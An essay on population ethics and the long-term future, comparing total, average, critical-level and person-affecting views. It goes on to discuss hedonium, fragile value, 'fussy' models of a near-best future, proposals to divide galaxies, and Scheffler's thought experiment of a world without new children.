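Three imagined futures make the views easier to compare. Future A has 10 billion people with a welfare of 80 each, future B has 10¹⁵ people with a welfare of 1 each, and future C has nobody. A life with zero welfare is neither worth living nor worse than nothing, so people in A have excellent lives, while those in B have lives barely worth living. Parfit described people like those in B as never suffering but having nothing except "muzak and potatoes". At 10 billion people per star, B's population would need only 100,000 stars.

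On the total view, we add up everyone's welfare. On the average view, we divide that sum by the number of people. On a critical-level view, we subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding, so a new life improves the outcome only if its welfare is above that level. On a person-affecting view, one outcome is better than another only if it is better for particular people. The table assumes that the critical level is 5 and that nobody in A or B exists yet.

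| View | A | B | C | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 8 × 10¹¹ | 10¹⁵ | 0 | B, A, C |
| Average | 80 | 1 | Undefined | A, B (C has no average) |
| Critical level of 5 | 7.5 × 10¹¹ | −4 × 10¹⁵ | 0 | A, C, B |
| Person-affecting | No score | No score | No score | None is better or worse |

The person-affecting view gives no ranking because the people in A and the people in B are different people. This is normal for choices about the distant future, since almost any policy with large effects also changes who has children and when, and therefore who is born. But if the 10 billion people in A already existed, and the only way to reach B or C was to kill them, A would be better for them and would rank first on this view.

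The average view also has trouble with populated worlds. Parfit imagined a population in torment whose children would suffer slightly less than their parents. Having the children would raise the average, so the average view implies that it would improve the world. Most population ethicists find this absurd. But Mogensen reports that in experiments he ran with colleagues, non-philosophers who compared concrete populations tended to approve of adding miserable people when it raised the average. When they considered the question in the abstract, they slightly disapproved.

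The critical-level view ranks A above B, but it also ranks an empty universe above one in which every life is worth living. It also implies that B is worse than a future of a trillion people, each with a welfare of −100, since that future scores about −10¹⁴. A lower critical level might avoid this, but any level below 0.999 makes B better than A again.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

On the total view, B is 1,250 times as good as A. The ranking doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A's total is 800 billion, so any population of more than 800 billion people at a welfare of 1 is better. If we reduced everyone's welfare in B to a thousandth, B's total would still be a trillion, which is more than A's. In general, if N people have a high welfare h, then more than N × h ÷ e people with any positive welfare e, however small, make a better outcome. So for any population with very good lives, there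 is a better one whose members have lives barely worth living, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion.

Some total utilitarians accept it, and they can point out that a life barely worth living is as hard to picture as 10¹⁵ people. A reader who thinks of muzak and potatoes probably imagines being bored by them, and so may be imagining a life with negative welfare. This is a reasonable doubt about the intuition, but such mistakes would have to account for a very large difference. People in A might have deep friendships and great music, and it is hard to believe that giving these up for a larger number of mildly pleasant lives would be an improvement.

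Another response is to count two kinds of welfare separately. Mogensen describes a version that Teruji Thomas and Jacob Nebel have recently revived. It represents each person's welfare as two numbers, one for something like John Stuart Mill's "higher pleasures" and one for lower pleasures. We add up each number across people and compare the totals for higher pleasures first, using the totals for lower pleasures only to break ties. If all the welfare in A comes from higher pleasures and all the welfare in B comes from lower ones, A is better however many people B has.

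Giving higher pleasures priority over lower ones should appeal to people who value appreciation, since they could count appreciation as a higher pleasure and muzak as a lower one. But this view has the same difficulty as the claim that appreciation outranks any quantity of unseen beauty. On the simple version, one person's slightest higher pleasure is worth more than any amount of muzak. Nebel's version avoids some of this difficulty by giving higher pleasure absolute priority only when the difference in higher pleasure is large enough.

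### Making people happy and making happy people

The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson rejected the basic premise of the total view. He thought we are morally required to make people happy, but not to create more happy people. On his view, a child's happiness matters if she will exist, but the happiness she would have is no reason to bring her into existence. Torres notes that Narveson therefore saw nothing bad in people voluntarily having no children, even if humanity died out as a result.

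Many people have the intuition that adding a happy person to the world is neutral. It explains why a couple who choose not to have children do not seem to make the world worse. But the philosopher John Broome showed that it is hard to say what "neutral" means here.

The obvious meaning is that the world is equally good with or without the extra person. Suppose Ann exists whatever happens, with a welfare of 5. Adding Ben with a welfare of either 5 or 6 would then leave the world equally good. But this makes the two worlds with Ben equally good, which hardly anyone can accept, since he is better off in one of them and Ann is no worse off.

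So defenders of neutrality usually say that a world with an extra happy person is neither better nor worse than the world without her, and not exactly as good either. This avoids the contradiction, but it has a strange consequence in the following case.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ann alone | 5 | Never exists |
| Ben has a meagre life | 5 | 1 |
| Equal lives | 4 | 4 |

If adding people is neutral, the world where Ben has a meagre life is not worse than the world where Ann is alone. The world with equal lives is better than the one where Ben's life is meagre, because the same people exist, their total welfare is higher and they share it equally. So the world with equal lives isn't worse than the world with Ann alone. But it differs from that world in only two ways. Ann is worse off, which is bad, and Ben exists, which was supposed to be neutral. His existence has somehow cancelled out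 her loss. Broome called this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can offset bad things.

Neutrality can also cancel out good things, as Mogensen points out. Suppose adding Ben, with a welfare of 1, raises Ann's welfare from 5 to 6. The result cannot be better than Ann alone with 5, because a world where both have 5 would be better than the result, and neutrality implies that even that world isn't better than Ann alone. This is awkward for someone who thinks, for instance, that humanity should continue because it would be a pity if nobody finished physics, because the billions of happy people needed to finish it could cancel out the value of finishing it.

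Broome concluded that we should give up neutrality. Several philosophers would rather give up the assumption that something bad plus something neutral must be bad. Frick proposed that whether one outcome is better than another can depend on what other options are available. For example, if equal lives are possible, choosing the meagre life for Ben is unjust to him, and that injustice makes the outcome worse. Mogensen objects that the outcomes might come about naturally, without anyone choosing them. This seems right, because an axiology has to rank those outcomes too.

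### Miserable lives

Almost nobody is neutral about adding people whose lives would be worse than nothing. The usual view is therefore asymmetric, holding that creating a miserable person makes the world worse but creating a happy one does not make it better. This matches what many people think about having children. If a couple know that their child would live in constant agony, they have a strong reason not to conceive it, but if they know that the child would be happy, they seem free to decide either way.

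The asymmetry can look alarming when applied to a galaxy. If one person in a million in B is miserable, that is a billion miserable people, and if the other lives count for nothing, the empty future C seems clearly better. The philosopher Nils Holtug used this sort of argument to claim that the asymmetry favours extinction even if nearly everyone would be happy.

Mogensen replies that the argument again assumes that something bad plus something neutral is bad, and that people who accept the asymmetry already have good reason to reject this. He supports this with another example, which starts with Ann alone at 5 and adds Ben and Csaba at 1 each. By neutrality, the world with Ann alone is not better than the world with all three. The example then lowers Ben to −1 and raises Csaba to 5, which seems an improvement because Csaba gains twice as much as Ben loses. So the world with Ann alone isn't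 better than this last world either, even though Ben's life there is not worth living.

The asymmetry therefore need not imply that an empty galaxy is better than one with a few miserable people. But it avoids this implication by being greedy, which also makes it hard to show that the populated galaxy is better.

### People as containers

Critics of the total view often say that it treats people as mere containers of value. Torres, who also uses the word "containers", adds that the view treats them as fungible, meaning that one is as good as another. If happiness is what matters, and it makes no difference whose it is, then a new happy person seems to make up for one who has died.

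Suppose a painless poison kills the 10 billion people in A halfway through their lives, so that each has a lifetime welfare of 40 instead of 80. Then 10 billion new people appear, each also with a lifetime welfare of 40. Total welfare is the same as before, so the outcome is no worse on the total view. It is worse on a critical-level view with a level of 5, which subtracts 5 for each of 20 billion people instead of 10 billion. According to Mogensen, some philosophers adopt such a view partly because it favours long lives.

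A utilitarian can reply that the critics have misunderstood why she adds up happiness. She thinks happiness is good because it is good for the people who have it, and she adds it up to give everyone's happiness the same weight when people's interests conflict. A doctor with one dose and two equally ill patients may have no reason to save one rather than the other, but she need not see them as interchangeable. Whichever patient dies, she can regret that person's death in particular, and the other's recovery doesn't make it any less of a loss to the one who died.

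The reply works better for people who exist than for people who might. If we leave a galaxy empty, there is nobody in particular whose loss the utilitarian could regret. She can say that the people in B would have lives that were good for them, and that this is reason enough to want them to exist. But Narveson and others who are neutral about adding people deny that this is reason enough. Some utilitarians may willingly accept the charge. Mogensen notes that on some interpretations of total utilitarianism, interests matter morally but the individuals who have them do not matter in their own right.

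### Peace, near-extinction and extinction

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third was very much greater than the difference between the first and second, though he expected most people to say the opposite.

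His reason is that the survivors of near-extinction could rebuild. If 8 billion people are alive, the war that kills 99% of them leaves 80 million. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that if humanity lasted another 10 million years with a stable population and lifespans of a century, 500 trillion people would be born. Killing the last 80 million would prevent all those lives, over 60,000 times the number of people alive before the war. This assumes that the 80 million would recover. If they would die out within a few generations because the war had ruined the world, the difference between the two wars would be much smaller.

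Schubert (2018) explains in *Psychology of existential risk* that Parfit's guess about most people is a psychological hypothesis, separate from his own ethical view. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested it in *The psychology of existential risk*, using a slightly altered version of the three outcomes. Their 2,507 participants were members of the general public in the UK and the US, and UK students. The participants thought that humanity should prevent its extinction but, as Parfit had guessed, they generally did not find extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that leaves survivors who can recover.

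The team then varied the question. More people found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were an animal species instead of humans, when human extinction involved less direct harm, and when the team explicitly asked them to consider the long-term consequences. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people answered the original question as they did largely because they focused on the immediate deaths and suffering. People also found extinction uniquely bad when it meant losing a utopian future.

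These results give little support to the idea that most people are neutral about future lives. If they were, losing a utopia that nobody yet lives in should not matter to them, however good it would be. The results don't show that people accept the total view either, because the utopian version made the future better without making it more populous. Someone who preferred A to B could easily give the same answers.

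### Three positions on extinction

Torres distinguishes three positions on extinction: equivalence views, further-loss views and pro-extinctionism. Everyone in the debate, apart from a few extremists, thinks a catastrophe gets worse with every death, so a graph of its badness against the death toll would rise. The three positions differ on what happens to the line when the toll reaches 100%. Equivalence theorists such as Narveson think it stops rising. Further-loss theorists think it jumps, and Parfit thinks the jump is far larger than the whole rise before it. Pro-extinctionists think it falls, because they believe a world without humans would be better than one in which we continue to exist.

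A further-loss theorist can object even to an extinction that harms nobody. Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with one person choosing celibacy, but thought it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" if everyone refused to have children. His reason was utilitarian, but there are others. Torres mentions the loss of unfinished projects such as a complete theory of the universe, of the only beings we know of that can act for moral reasons, and of art that may be valuable for its own sake but would decay without people to look after it.

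Pro-extinctionists usually appeal to human suffering or to the harm we do to the rest of nature. Most oppose killing anyone. The philosopher David Benatar, for instance, accepts extinction only if it results from people choosing not to have children. One group, the Gaia Liberation Front, has called for exterminating humanity with engineered diseases, but Torres says such views are very rare.

The three positions do not match the axiologies one to one, because an axiology implies nothing about extinction without a forecast. Someone with a critical level of 5 who expects a future like A will think extinction involves an enormous further loss. If she comes to expect a future like B, she will have to agree with the pro-extinctionists that an empty world would be better, although her values have not changed. A total utilitarian who expects more misery than happiness will have to agree with them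 too.

### Whether human survival is good

Mogensen finds that many axiologies' implications for human survival depend on animals. The total view seems to support survival as long as future people have good lives, but people displace wildlife. Over about forty years, populations of land vertebrates fell by an average of 28% and those of sea vertebrates by 22%. If wild animals have lives barely worth living, and there would be vastly more of them without us, then choosing between humanity and wildlife resembles choosing between A and B. The total view might then favour the animals. Mogensen does not attempt the full calculation, and also notes in favour of human survival that only our descendants might be able to protect life on Earth when the Sun becomes too bright in about a billion years.

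On a critical-level view, if the level is high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, most animals' lives probably fall below it, even if they are worth living. Each of these animals then makes the world worse, and our destruction of wildlife counts in our favour. One can avoid this by setting a lower level for animals with less unified lives, perhaps zero for ants. But then, for any number of excellent human lives, some number of barely contented ants would be better.

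If the critical level is high, some futures that look prosperous also count as bad. The economist Robin Hanson predicts an economy of copied minds, like those in Bostrom's scenarios, in which copies that exist for only minutes or hours do most of the work. Even if a copy enjoys its existence, its lifetime welfare is likely to be tiny. A total utilitarian could welcome trillions of such copies, but a critical-level theorist would have to regard them as a catastrophe.

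On the average view, the value of our future depends on how well all the lives we cannot affect go. Most creatures that have ever lived on Earth were wild animals, and some writers think their lives were worse than nothing on average. If so, future people could raise the average even if their lives were slightly worse than nothing, and the view would count their existence as an improvement. Life on other planets would matter as well. It seems odd that we should need to know how well ancient fish or distant aliens have fared before deciding whether humanity should continue.

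Views on which the distribution of welfare matters tend to be more pessimistic. Prioritarians give more weight to a gain the worse off the person who gets it, which implies that a miserable life makes the world worse by more than an equally happy life makes it better. Egalitarians think inequality is bad in itself, and if its badness is the sum of the differences in welfare between people, every birth is likely to add to it. Suppose one person has a welfare of 10 and another has 20. If 998 more people arrive with a welfare of 20, the sum of the differences rises from 10 to 9,990. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius replies that equality may also be good in itself, and that the larger population has 498,501 pairs of equals, while the smaller one has none.

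Perfectionists value excellence in pursuits such as science, art and sport, apart from its effect on people's welfare. Thomas Hurka, a Canadian philosopher who defends a version of this view, thinks that averaging is much more plausible for excellence than for happiness. Mogensen's example is Francis Ford Coppola, who made *The Godfather*, its sequel, *The Conversation* and *Apocalypse Now* between 1972 and 1979. His career might have been a greater achievement if he had stopped making films in 1980, even though many of his later films would be respectable achievements for anyone else. If the same is true of civilisations, humanity could make its history worse by filling the galaxy with people who live comfortably but produce second-rate work. Someone who added up excellence instead would count all work with any merit as a gain.

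## A universe filled with copies of one best experience

A total utilitarian wants the most welfare that the available resources can produce, and crowds of barely contented people may be a wasteful way to produce it. If welfare is pleasure, it might be much better to design the smallest device that can feel intense pleasure and build as many copies as the available matter allows.

According to the EA Forum's *Hedonium*, Carl Shulman coined "hedonium" in 2012 for an arrangement of resources that produces as much pleasure as possible, and "dolorium" for the painful equivalent. Bostrom, in *Science AMA series*, describes how an AI with hedonism as its final goal might make hedonium. It would turn matter into computers that run minds in a state of euphoria, and leave out every mental faculty that pleasure doesn't need. Curiosity and an interest in other people might be among the first it left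 out. Once the AI had found the most efficient moment of bliss, it would have no reason to produce any other.

### From hedonism to hedonium

Hedonism and the total view don't quite imply that such a universe is best. The argument also needs some assumptions about copies and efficiency.

| Premise | Who rejects it |
|---|---|
| Only pleasure and pain have final value | Objective list theorists, and people who think enjoyment needs a worthwhile object |
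| Two identical pleasures are two pleasures, not one | People who think identical brains share a single experience |
| A pleasure adds the same value whatever else exists | People who value variety for its own sake |
| Value adds up across all possible beings, without limit | People with person-affecting views, and people who think value has a ceiling |
| One arrangement of matter yields the most pleasure for its cost | Hardly anyone, though nobody knows what the arrangement is |

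Suppose a tonne of matter could support either human lives with 1 unit of pleasure a year or hedonium with 1,000. On these premises, every tonne we keep for people produces 999 fewer units of pleasure a year than it could, and their friendships and discoveries cannot make up the difference.

A figure like 1,000 may not be far-fetched. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that a few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal or mating adds nearly as many. Natural selection may therefore have produced pains more intense than any pleasure. Engineers who designed minds from scratch could make pleasures as intense as the worst torments, or perhaps more intense. Shulman and Bostrom call this speculative, but it would be a strange coincidence if human brains had already reached the limit of possible pleasure.

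### What Yudkowsky means by fragile value

In his essay *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against the idea that only pleasure matters. He says that human values have many parts, and that losing just one of certain parts could make a future nearly worthless. His main example is boredom, meaning our desire not to do the same thing over and over. A mind with all our values except this one might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time.

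His other examples are a mind that turns itself into an experience machine and a mind that makes real discoveries without being conscious. He claims that more than one part of our values is this important, but not that every part is.

The argument also needs a reason to think that powerful minds might lack these parts. Yudkowsky argues that our kind of boredom is an accident of evolution, so an intelligent being need not eventually get bored. An agent with a goal has to explore its options, but only for as long as exploring is useful. After that, it can repeat the best option it has found, and it would see no fault in this because it would be judging by its own goals.

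Competition might preserve some curiosity, since a mind that stops learning will probably lose to rivals in a changing world. But a mind can be curious because curiosity is useful and still prefer to use the resources it wins to make copies of one experience.

Yudkowsky thinks non-human minds matter too. He says in the essay that he would welcome a galactic civilisation of beings who looked nothing like us and had pleasures he could not begin to share. In *Losing the Future*, he and Soares don't much care whether our successors have "two eyes or five eyes", as long as they live full lives and care about one another. Yudkowsky does think a good future has to inherit our values, because he doesn't expect them to reappear by chance. But an alien species that had evolved sympathy and boredom on its own could have a good future without inheriting anything from us.

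Yudkowsky uses "a good future" to mean one that is good by the standards of human values. A hedonist is human too, and can reply that she values only pleasure and that hedonium satisfies her values perfectly. Yudkowsky's argument shows that if most of us value more than pleasure, a future optimised for her values could be terrible by ours, but it does not refute her.

The case of boredom also supports a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky's claim in the 2009 essay that losing one dimension of value can leave the future "null". *Losing the Future* describes galaxies of tiny brains in maximum pleasure as a tragedy compared with the richer future that could have existed. A future can be tragic in this sense and still be very good. Many people who dislike hedonium would probably choose it over bare rock, and if so, they don't really think a future without variety is worthless.

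### Repetition without boredom

Hedonists can answer that boredom is bad only because it feels bad. Shulman and Bostrom list boredom and tolerance among the mechanisms that make human delight fade, and think engineers could weaken both in digital minds. The blog post *Against Against Boredom* compares a mind to a program searching for higher ground. Humans suffer when nothing improves, but a designer could make another mind for which staying at the same height felt like endless bliss.

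Readers who dislike the idea of repeating one perfect moment may be imagining that they would remember the earlier repetitions. But the beings in hedonium need not remember anything, so if the moment lasts a second, each copy could feel like the only one.

David Pearce, in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, observes that people rarely complain that sexual ecstasy lasts too long, or that they lose their sense of self during it. He suggests that the prospect of hedonium appeals to almost no one partly because it seems that the blissful matter "wouldn't be me". That gives someone a reason not to want their own body converted, but not much reason to think that a distant galaxy of bliss would be worse than a distant galaxy of people.

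A reader of *Against Against Boredom* objected that removing boredom improves our feelings but not our well-being. This is fair if well-being includes more than feelings, though it won't persuade a hedonist, who thinks it doesn't. For example, a musician who stopped getting bored might joyfully play the same three notes for forty years and never write the songs that boredom would have driven her to write.

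To see whether repetition is bad in itself, we need a case where the repeated lives aren't shallow. Suppose a billion people on a planet have long, happy lives full of friendship, music and discovery, and there are a billion exact copies of the planet, too far apart for anyone to find out about the others. Nobody is bored, and everyone's friends are real. If a billion different planets would be better, it must be because variety across lives is valuable in itself.

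The value of this variety would be odd in one way, because nobody on any of the planets could tell whether the others were copies. The variety would be as invisible as the beauty of Moore's unseen world. Anyone who thinks unseen beauty is worthless but unseen variety is valuable needs to explain the difference. A library with a million copies of *Middlemarch* seems hardly better than a library with one because readers can share a copy, but on the copied planets a different person has each copy of the experience.

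### Is a second copy a second experience?

Another objection is that there would be only one experience, however many devices there were. Zuboff (1990) imagines your brain and an identical one at opposite ends of an operating table, with a researcher giving both the same stimulation. The researcher swaps matching quarters of the two brains, one pair at a time, until the brains have changed places. You never seem to move, yet your original brain is now at the far end. Zuboff concludes that you were at both ends all along.

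Bostrom calls this view Unification in *Quantity of experience* (2006) and defends the opposite view, Duplication. According to Duplication, two brains in identical states have two experiences that feel the same. Bostrom thinks there are two streams of experience throughout Zuboff's case, whichever brain we say has moved.

Bostrom's main argument against Unification is that, if it were true, copying a brain in agony would add no pain to the world, so pain would be no reason to object to the copying. If the universe is infinite, as it may be, chance has probably already produced every possible human brain state somewhere. Unification would then imply that nobody on Earth can cause any new pain or pleasure. Your brain might even start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, because it had entered a state that existed nowhere else, and stop at 10:34. These consequences seem bad enough to reject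 Unification.

An infinite universe is also a problem for people who value variety. If every possible life already exists somewhere, nothing we do can make the universe as a whole more varied. People who value variety would have to care about variety in the part of the universe that we can affect.

Duplication also has the strange consequence that a hedonist could apparently double the pleasure in her universe by adding insulation to its computers. Bostrom imagines splitting every wire and component of a conscious computer lengthwise. He thinks there is one experience while current can still cross between the halves, and two once a thin sheet of insulation separates them, because each half could then run without the other.

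It seems more natural to count every copy's welfare in full and treat variety as a separate good than to discount the second copy. One might think that perhaps the second copy is worth less than the first, because so much valuable pleasure should not be that easy to create. But this makes pain hard to handle. If someone inserted the insulation into a computer in agony, most people who accept Duplication would count the second agony in full. They could still discount the second pleasure, but each copy's pleasure is just as good for the one who has it, even if another copy exists. If variety is a separate good, the value of a universe of copies depends on how variety combines with welfare.

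### Multiplying instead of adding

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how hard it would be for a surviving civilisation to achieve a near-best future, which they call a eutopia. They suggest that the values of different goods may multiply together. In their toy model, a future scores between 0 and 1 on each of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, and its value is the product of the scores.

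If a future's value is the product of its scores on five factors, a future that scores one half on each has ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 3%, of the maximum value. If value were the average of the scores, it would have 50%. The universe of copies could score 1 on happiness and nearly 0 on diversity, so the product would be nearly 0. Moorhouse and MacAskill make the same point about a future of happy, free clones.

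They then suppose that each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth only 0.034, while one better than 99.9% of them is worth 0.48. About 1.5% of futures are worth at least half that much.

Saying that a future is worth 3% of the best one means that a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a 3% chance of the best future and a 97% chance of extinction. Few people would give up a pleasant civilisation for that gamble, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view is not intuitively obvious. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse adds that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one need not be barren or hollow, and could be our own world with all the pain removed.

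The model's results depend heavily on its assumptions. If the score for diversity could not fall below one half, an otherwise perfect universe of copies would lose half its value instead of nearly all of it. Another assumption is that the scores vary independently, but a civilisation wise enough to get one thing right might well get the others right too. If all five scores rose and fell together, the average future would be worth about 17% of the maximum instead of 3%.

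The number of factors is also somewhat arbitrary. If we divide happiness into intensity and duration and score each separately, the average value of the future halves, though nothing about the future has changed. The blog post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future could be worth 10²⁰ times less than the best one. The post takes this as a reason to think that improving the future might matter astronomically more than surviving, but it could equally be a reason to distrust the model.

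The same post objects that a score between 0 and 1 leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, such as one that spreads suffering wildlife across the universe. Allowing negative scores would not fix this, because a civilisation that scored −1 for happiness and −1 for autonomy would get +1 when the two were multiplied, and its misery and oppression would count as good.

### When value grows with resources

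Moorhouse and MacAskill have a separate argument that does not need multiplication. It assumes that value is linear, meaning that twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. Each region of space then contributes value independently of the others. They infer that some arrangement yields the most value for the resources it uses, and that the best outcome repeats it as often as possible. The arrangement might be a whole planet over an entire epoch, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

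So an objective list theorist with a linear view would also want a universe of copies, unless several arrangements tied for first place. Her copies would be of something richer, perhaps the planet of friends and musicians. Rejecting hedonism isn't enough to avoid this result. She also has to say that the value a planet adds depends on what the other planets are like.

Linear views also make most pleasant futures look like failures. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, free to live almost as they like, with very little suffering among animals or digital minds. They estimate that we could affect 20 billion galaxies, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value if the rest went unused. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise,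 is vastly better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that this can seem fanatical.

A natural response is that extra resources add less and less value, and that the total never passes some limit. But it matters what the limit applies to.

If the limit on value applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilisations, humanity adds only a small fraction of the total. Over such a small range, the curve relating value to the amount of good things is almost straight, so the view is linear in practice. If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, and is low enough, the common-sense utopia could already be most of the way to it. A hedonist with this second view would have little reason to fill a second galaxy with hedonium after the first.

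Even then, a good future may be hard to reach. One way to apply the limit is to total good and bad things separately, with a limit on each. Suppose one star system's worth of good things gets halfway to the upper limit, and bad things count equally. A civilisation could then fill every galaxy with good lives and still lose half the possible value if a single star system's worth of lives went badly. The alternative is to subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. This makes a good future easier to reach, but a million galaxies of misery, a million of happiness and one common-sense utopia would together count as a mostly great future.

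Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are "fussy", meaning that on these views few futures are nearly as good as the best. Their argument covers only views that can rank every pair of prospects, which usually excludes views that are neutral about adding happy people. But among the views it does cover, fewer than one might expect seem to imply that a pleasant solar system would be nearly as good as the best future.

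### Dividing the universe

People who disagree about whether hedonium is the best use of a galaxy could divide the galaxies. Bostrom suggested this in *Superintelligence*, as Haggstrom (2014) recounts in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*. Converting everything to hedonium would probably kill us all, since running human brains is not an efficient way to produce pleasure. Bostrom would be inclined to convert everything except the Milky Way, where humans and other animals could flourish for billions of years. He says this doesn't give morality absolute priority but is compatible with giving it great weight, because the result would be nearly as great a good, "in fractional terms", as converting everything.

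Haggstrom disagrees. He thinks the choice should depend only on what happens in the Milky Way, because the other galaxies are the same either way. Bostrom might be choosing 10²⁴ thriving beings there over 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. To Haggstrom, defending that choice by pointing to the hedonium elsewhere may be like excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. He admits, though, that he shares Bostrom's preference and might be misled by the fractions himself.

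Haggstrom is right if value is linear in the number of galaxies converted. But if there is a limit on the value humanity can add, and converting the other galaxies has nearly reached it, converting one more would add almost nothing and fractions would be a sensible guide.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes a similar division. It is part of a larger plan to have AIs make most of the important decisions once they are trustworthy and better than people at moral philosophy. Existing human values could continue to govern the solar system and perhaps a larger region around it, while the AIs used distant space to produce as much value as possible. Humans might make serious moral mistakes in their own region, but he thinks the arrangement is worthwhile anyway.

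His proposal does not assume hedonism is true. The AIs would pursue whatever they found to be objectively best or, if nothing was, a compromise between reasonable human values. Vast numbers of happy digital minds are one possible outcome, but people who agreed to the division would not know the outcome in advance.

Many people might accept it anyway, because they care mostly about what happens on and around Earth. Reaching the distant galaxies would also take a very long time. Pearce, who proposes a similar compromise, thinks most people would shrug if someone turned a rock on the far side of the Moon into hedonium. But Bentham's Bulldog concedes that many would be horrified if the best use of space turned out to resemble the Repugnant Conclusion.

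A hedonist with a linear view would prefer to have everything, but she could accept the division as a compromise. If humans keep the Milky Way, she loses only one galaxy in 20 billion, so the agreement is well worth making if it makes her even slightly more likely to get the rest. This does not answer Haggstrom, because the programmer he was discussing is free to choose either outcome and has nobody to bargain with.

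Someone who wants varied, full lives everywhere has much less reason to agree to keep one galaxy and give the hedonist the rest. If she also thinks that value grows with resources, she loses a great deal by giving up all the other galaxies to a use she may consider nearly worthless. Both she and the hedonist care about distant space, so giving it up would be a large loss for either of them, and she would do better to ask for half the galaxies.

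## A world in which no more children are born

Most people would be dismayed to learn that nobody will ever have another child, even though this would shorten no one's life and people who never exist can't miss anything. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) argues that this dismay reveals how much our own lives depend on people we will never meet. By "afterlife" he means only that other human beings will go on living after we die. He does not believe in a religious afterlife and writes for readers who don't either.

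### The asteroid and the empty nurseries

In Scheffler's doomsday scenario, you will live a normal lifespan, but you know that a giant asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler thinks few people would be indifferent just because they would already be dead. He infers that things other than our own experiences matter to us, as Nozick did from the experience machine. He argues that our distress at the thought of the asteroid can't be all that matters to us, because we would have nothing to be distressed about if the event itself did not matter.

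Scheffler also doubts that many of us would weigh the asteroid's good effects against its bad ones. It would end all love and creativity, but also all torture and genocide, and it isn't immediately obvious which outweighs the other. He thinks that if we don't weigh them, this is a sign that we care about more than getting the best consequences. This is weaker evidence, because people in shock rarely calculate, and some may already feel sure of the answer. Scheffler mentions a reply of this kind in a footnote and finds it implausible, but does not argue against it.

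Scheffler then asks which of our projects would lose their appeal. Cancer research is an obvious candidate, because a cure may be a long way off and most of its value would come from helping many people over a long time. Much other science has at least one of these features, and so do political reform and building bridges. He is less sure about novels and works of history. He expects people would be less inclined to have children, and that personal comforts and pleasures would be affected least.

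The asteroid also kills everyone you love who outlives you by a month, which could explain most of the dismay. Scheffler's infertility scenario, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), removes this complication. People can no longer reproduce, so everyone knows that they belong to the last generation, but nobody has to die early. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, James's characters lose interest even in food, sex, art and nature. The handout quotes her list of their symptoms, which begins with "lassitude, depression, ill-defined malaise".

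Scheffler's "afterlife conjecture" is that people in a world where no more children are born would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them and care less how they turned out. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* lists what the conjecture might cover, from medical research to the pleasures of food, drink and sex, and describes it as more provocative further down the list.

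### What we would feel and what we should feel

The conjecture is a prediction about how people would react. It could be true even if the reaction were a mistake, just as someone with a fear of flying may be unable to enjoy the week before a safe flight. A further claim is that the activities really would be worth less, which would justify the reaction. Neither claim implies that it would be good for future people to exist. A composer might need an audience in 2100 for her work to feel worthwhile, but not care whether that audience had happy lives. Another composer might carry on working cheerfully after the last birth and still think it terrible that so many good lives would never begin.

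Scheffler tries to show that extinction would do more than lower our spirits. He argues that a shortage of a dietary mineral might also make us lose confidence in what we do, but we would not regard the shortage as a reason to think our work worthless, as we would the end of humanity. This is still a claim about how we would see things, though it makes the reaction look less like a symptom.

For cancer research, the reaction seems reasonable, since it is pointless to pursue a goal that nobody can reach. Scheffler accepts this, but finds it striking how willingly people ordinarily work towards goals they do not expect anyone to reach until after they are dead. The philosopher Mark Johnston similarly says in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* that demoralisation at doomsday is understandable quite apart from how we feel about our own deaths. But the explanation for cancer research doesn't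 obviously apply to dinner, since enjoying a meal has never depended on there being later generations.

Even cancer research would keep much of its value in the infertile world. The youngest people there could live for about another eighty years, and would be most likely to need a cure near the end of their lives. If doctors gave up the research, they would be abandoning people already alive who would later become patients.

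### Would value drain away?

Susan Wolf, in her reply to Scheffler, argues that we could still find value in our present existence if we learned that no more generations would come, and that this would motivate us to live worthwhile lives. J. D. Gray goes further and thinks the infertility scenario is better evidence against Scheffler than for him. The things people valued might change, but they could still value plenty. Someone who cares mainly about helping others could help those around her. A philosopher could keep working on a problem that nobody will solve, because thinking about it well may be worthwhile in itself. Gray adds that Scheffler can't drop the infertility scenario, since he needs it to show that the reaction to doomsday isn't only grief for particular people.

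James's characters have other reasons to despair. Hiller (2023) points out in *Valuing the “Afterlife”* that people in the novel hoard goods because no younger generation will look after them in old age, and that the hoarding helps to ruin their society. In the 2006 film, a baby is eventually born and the factions go on fighting. Gray thinks the last few people alive would also be lonely, which is bad whatever one believes about posterity.

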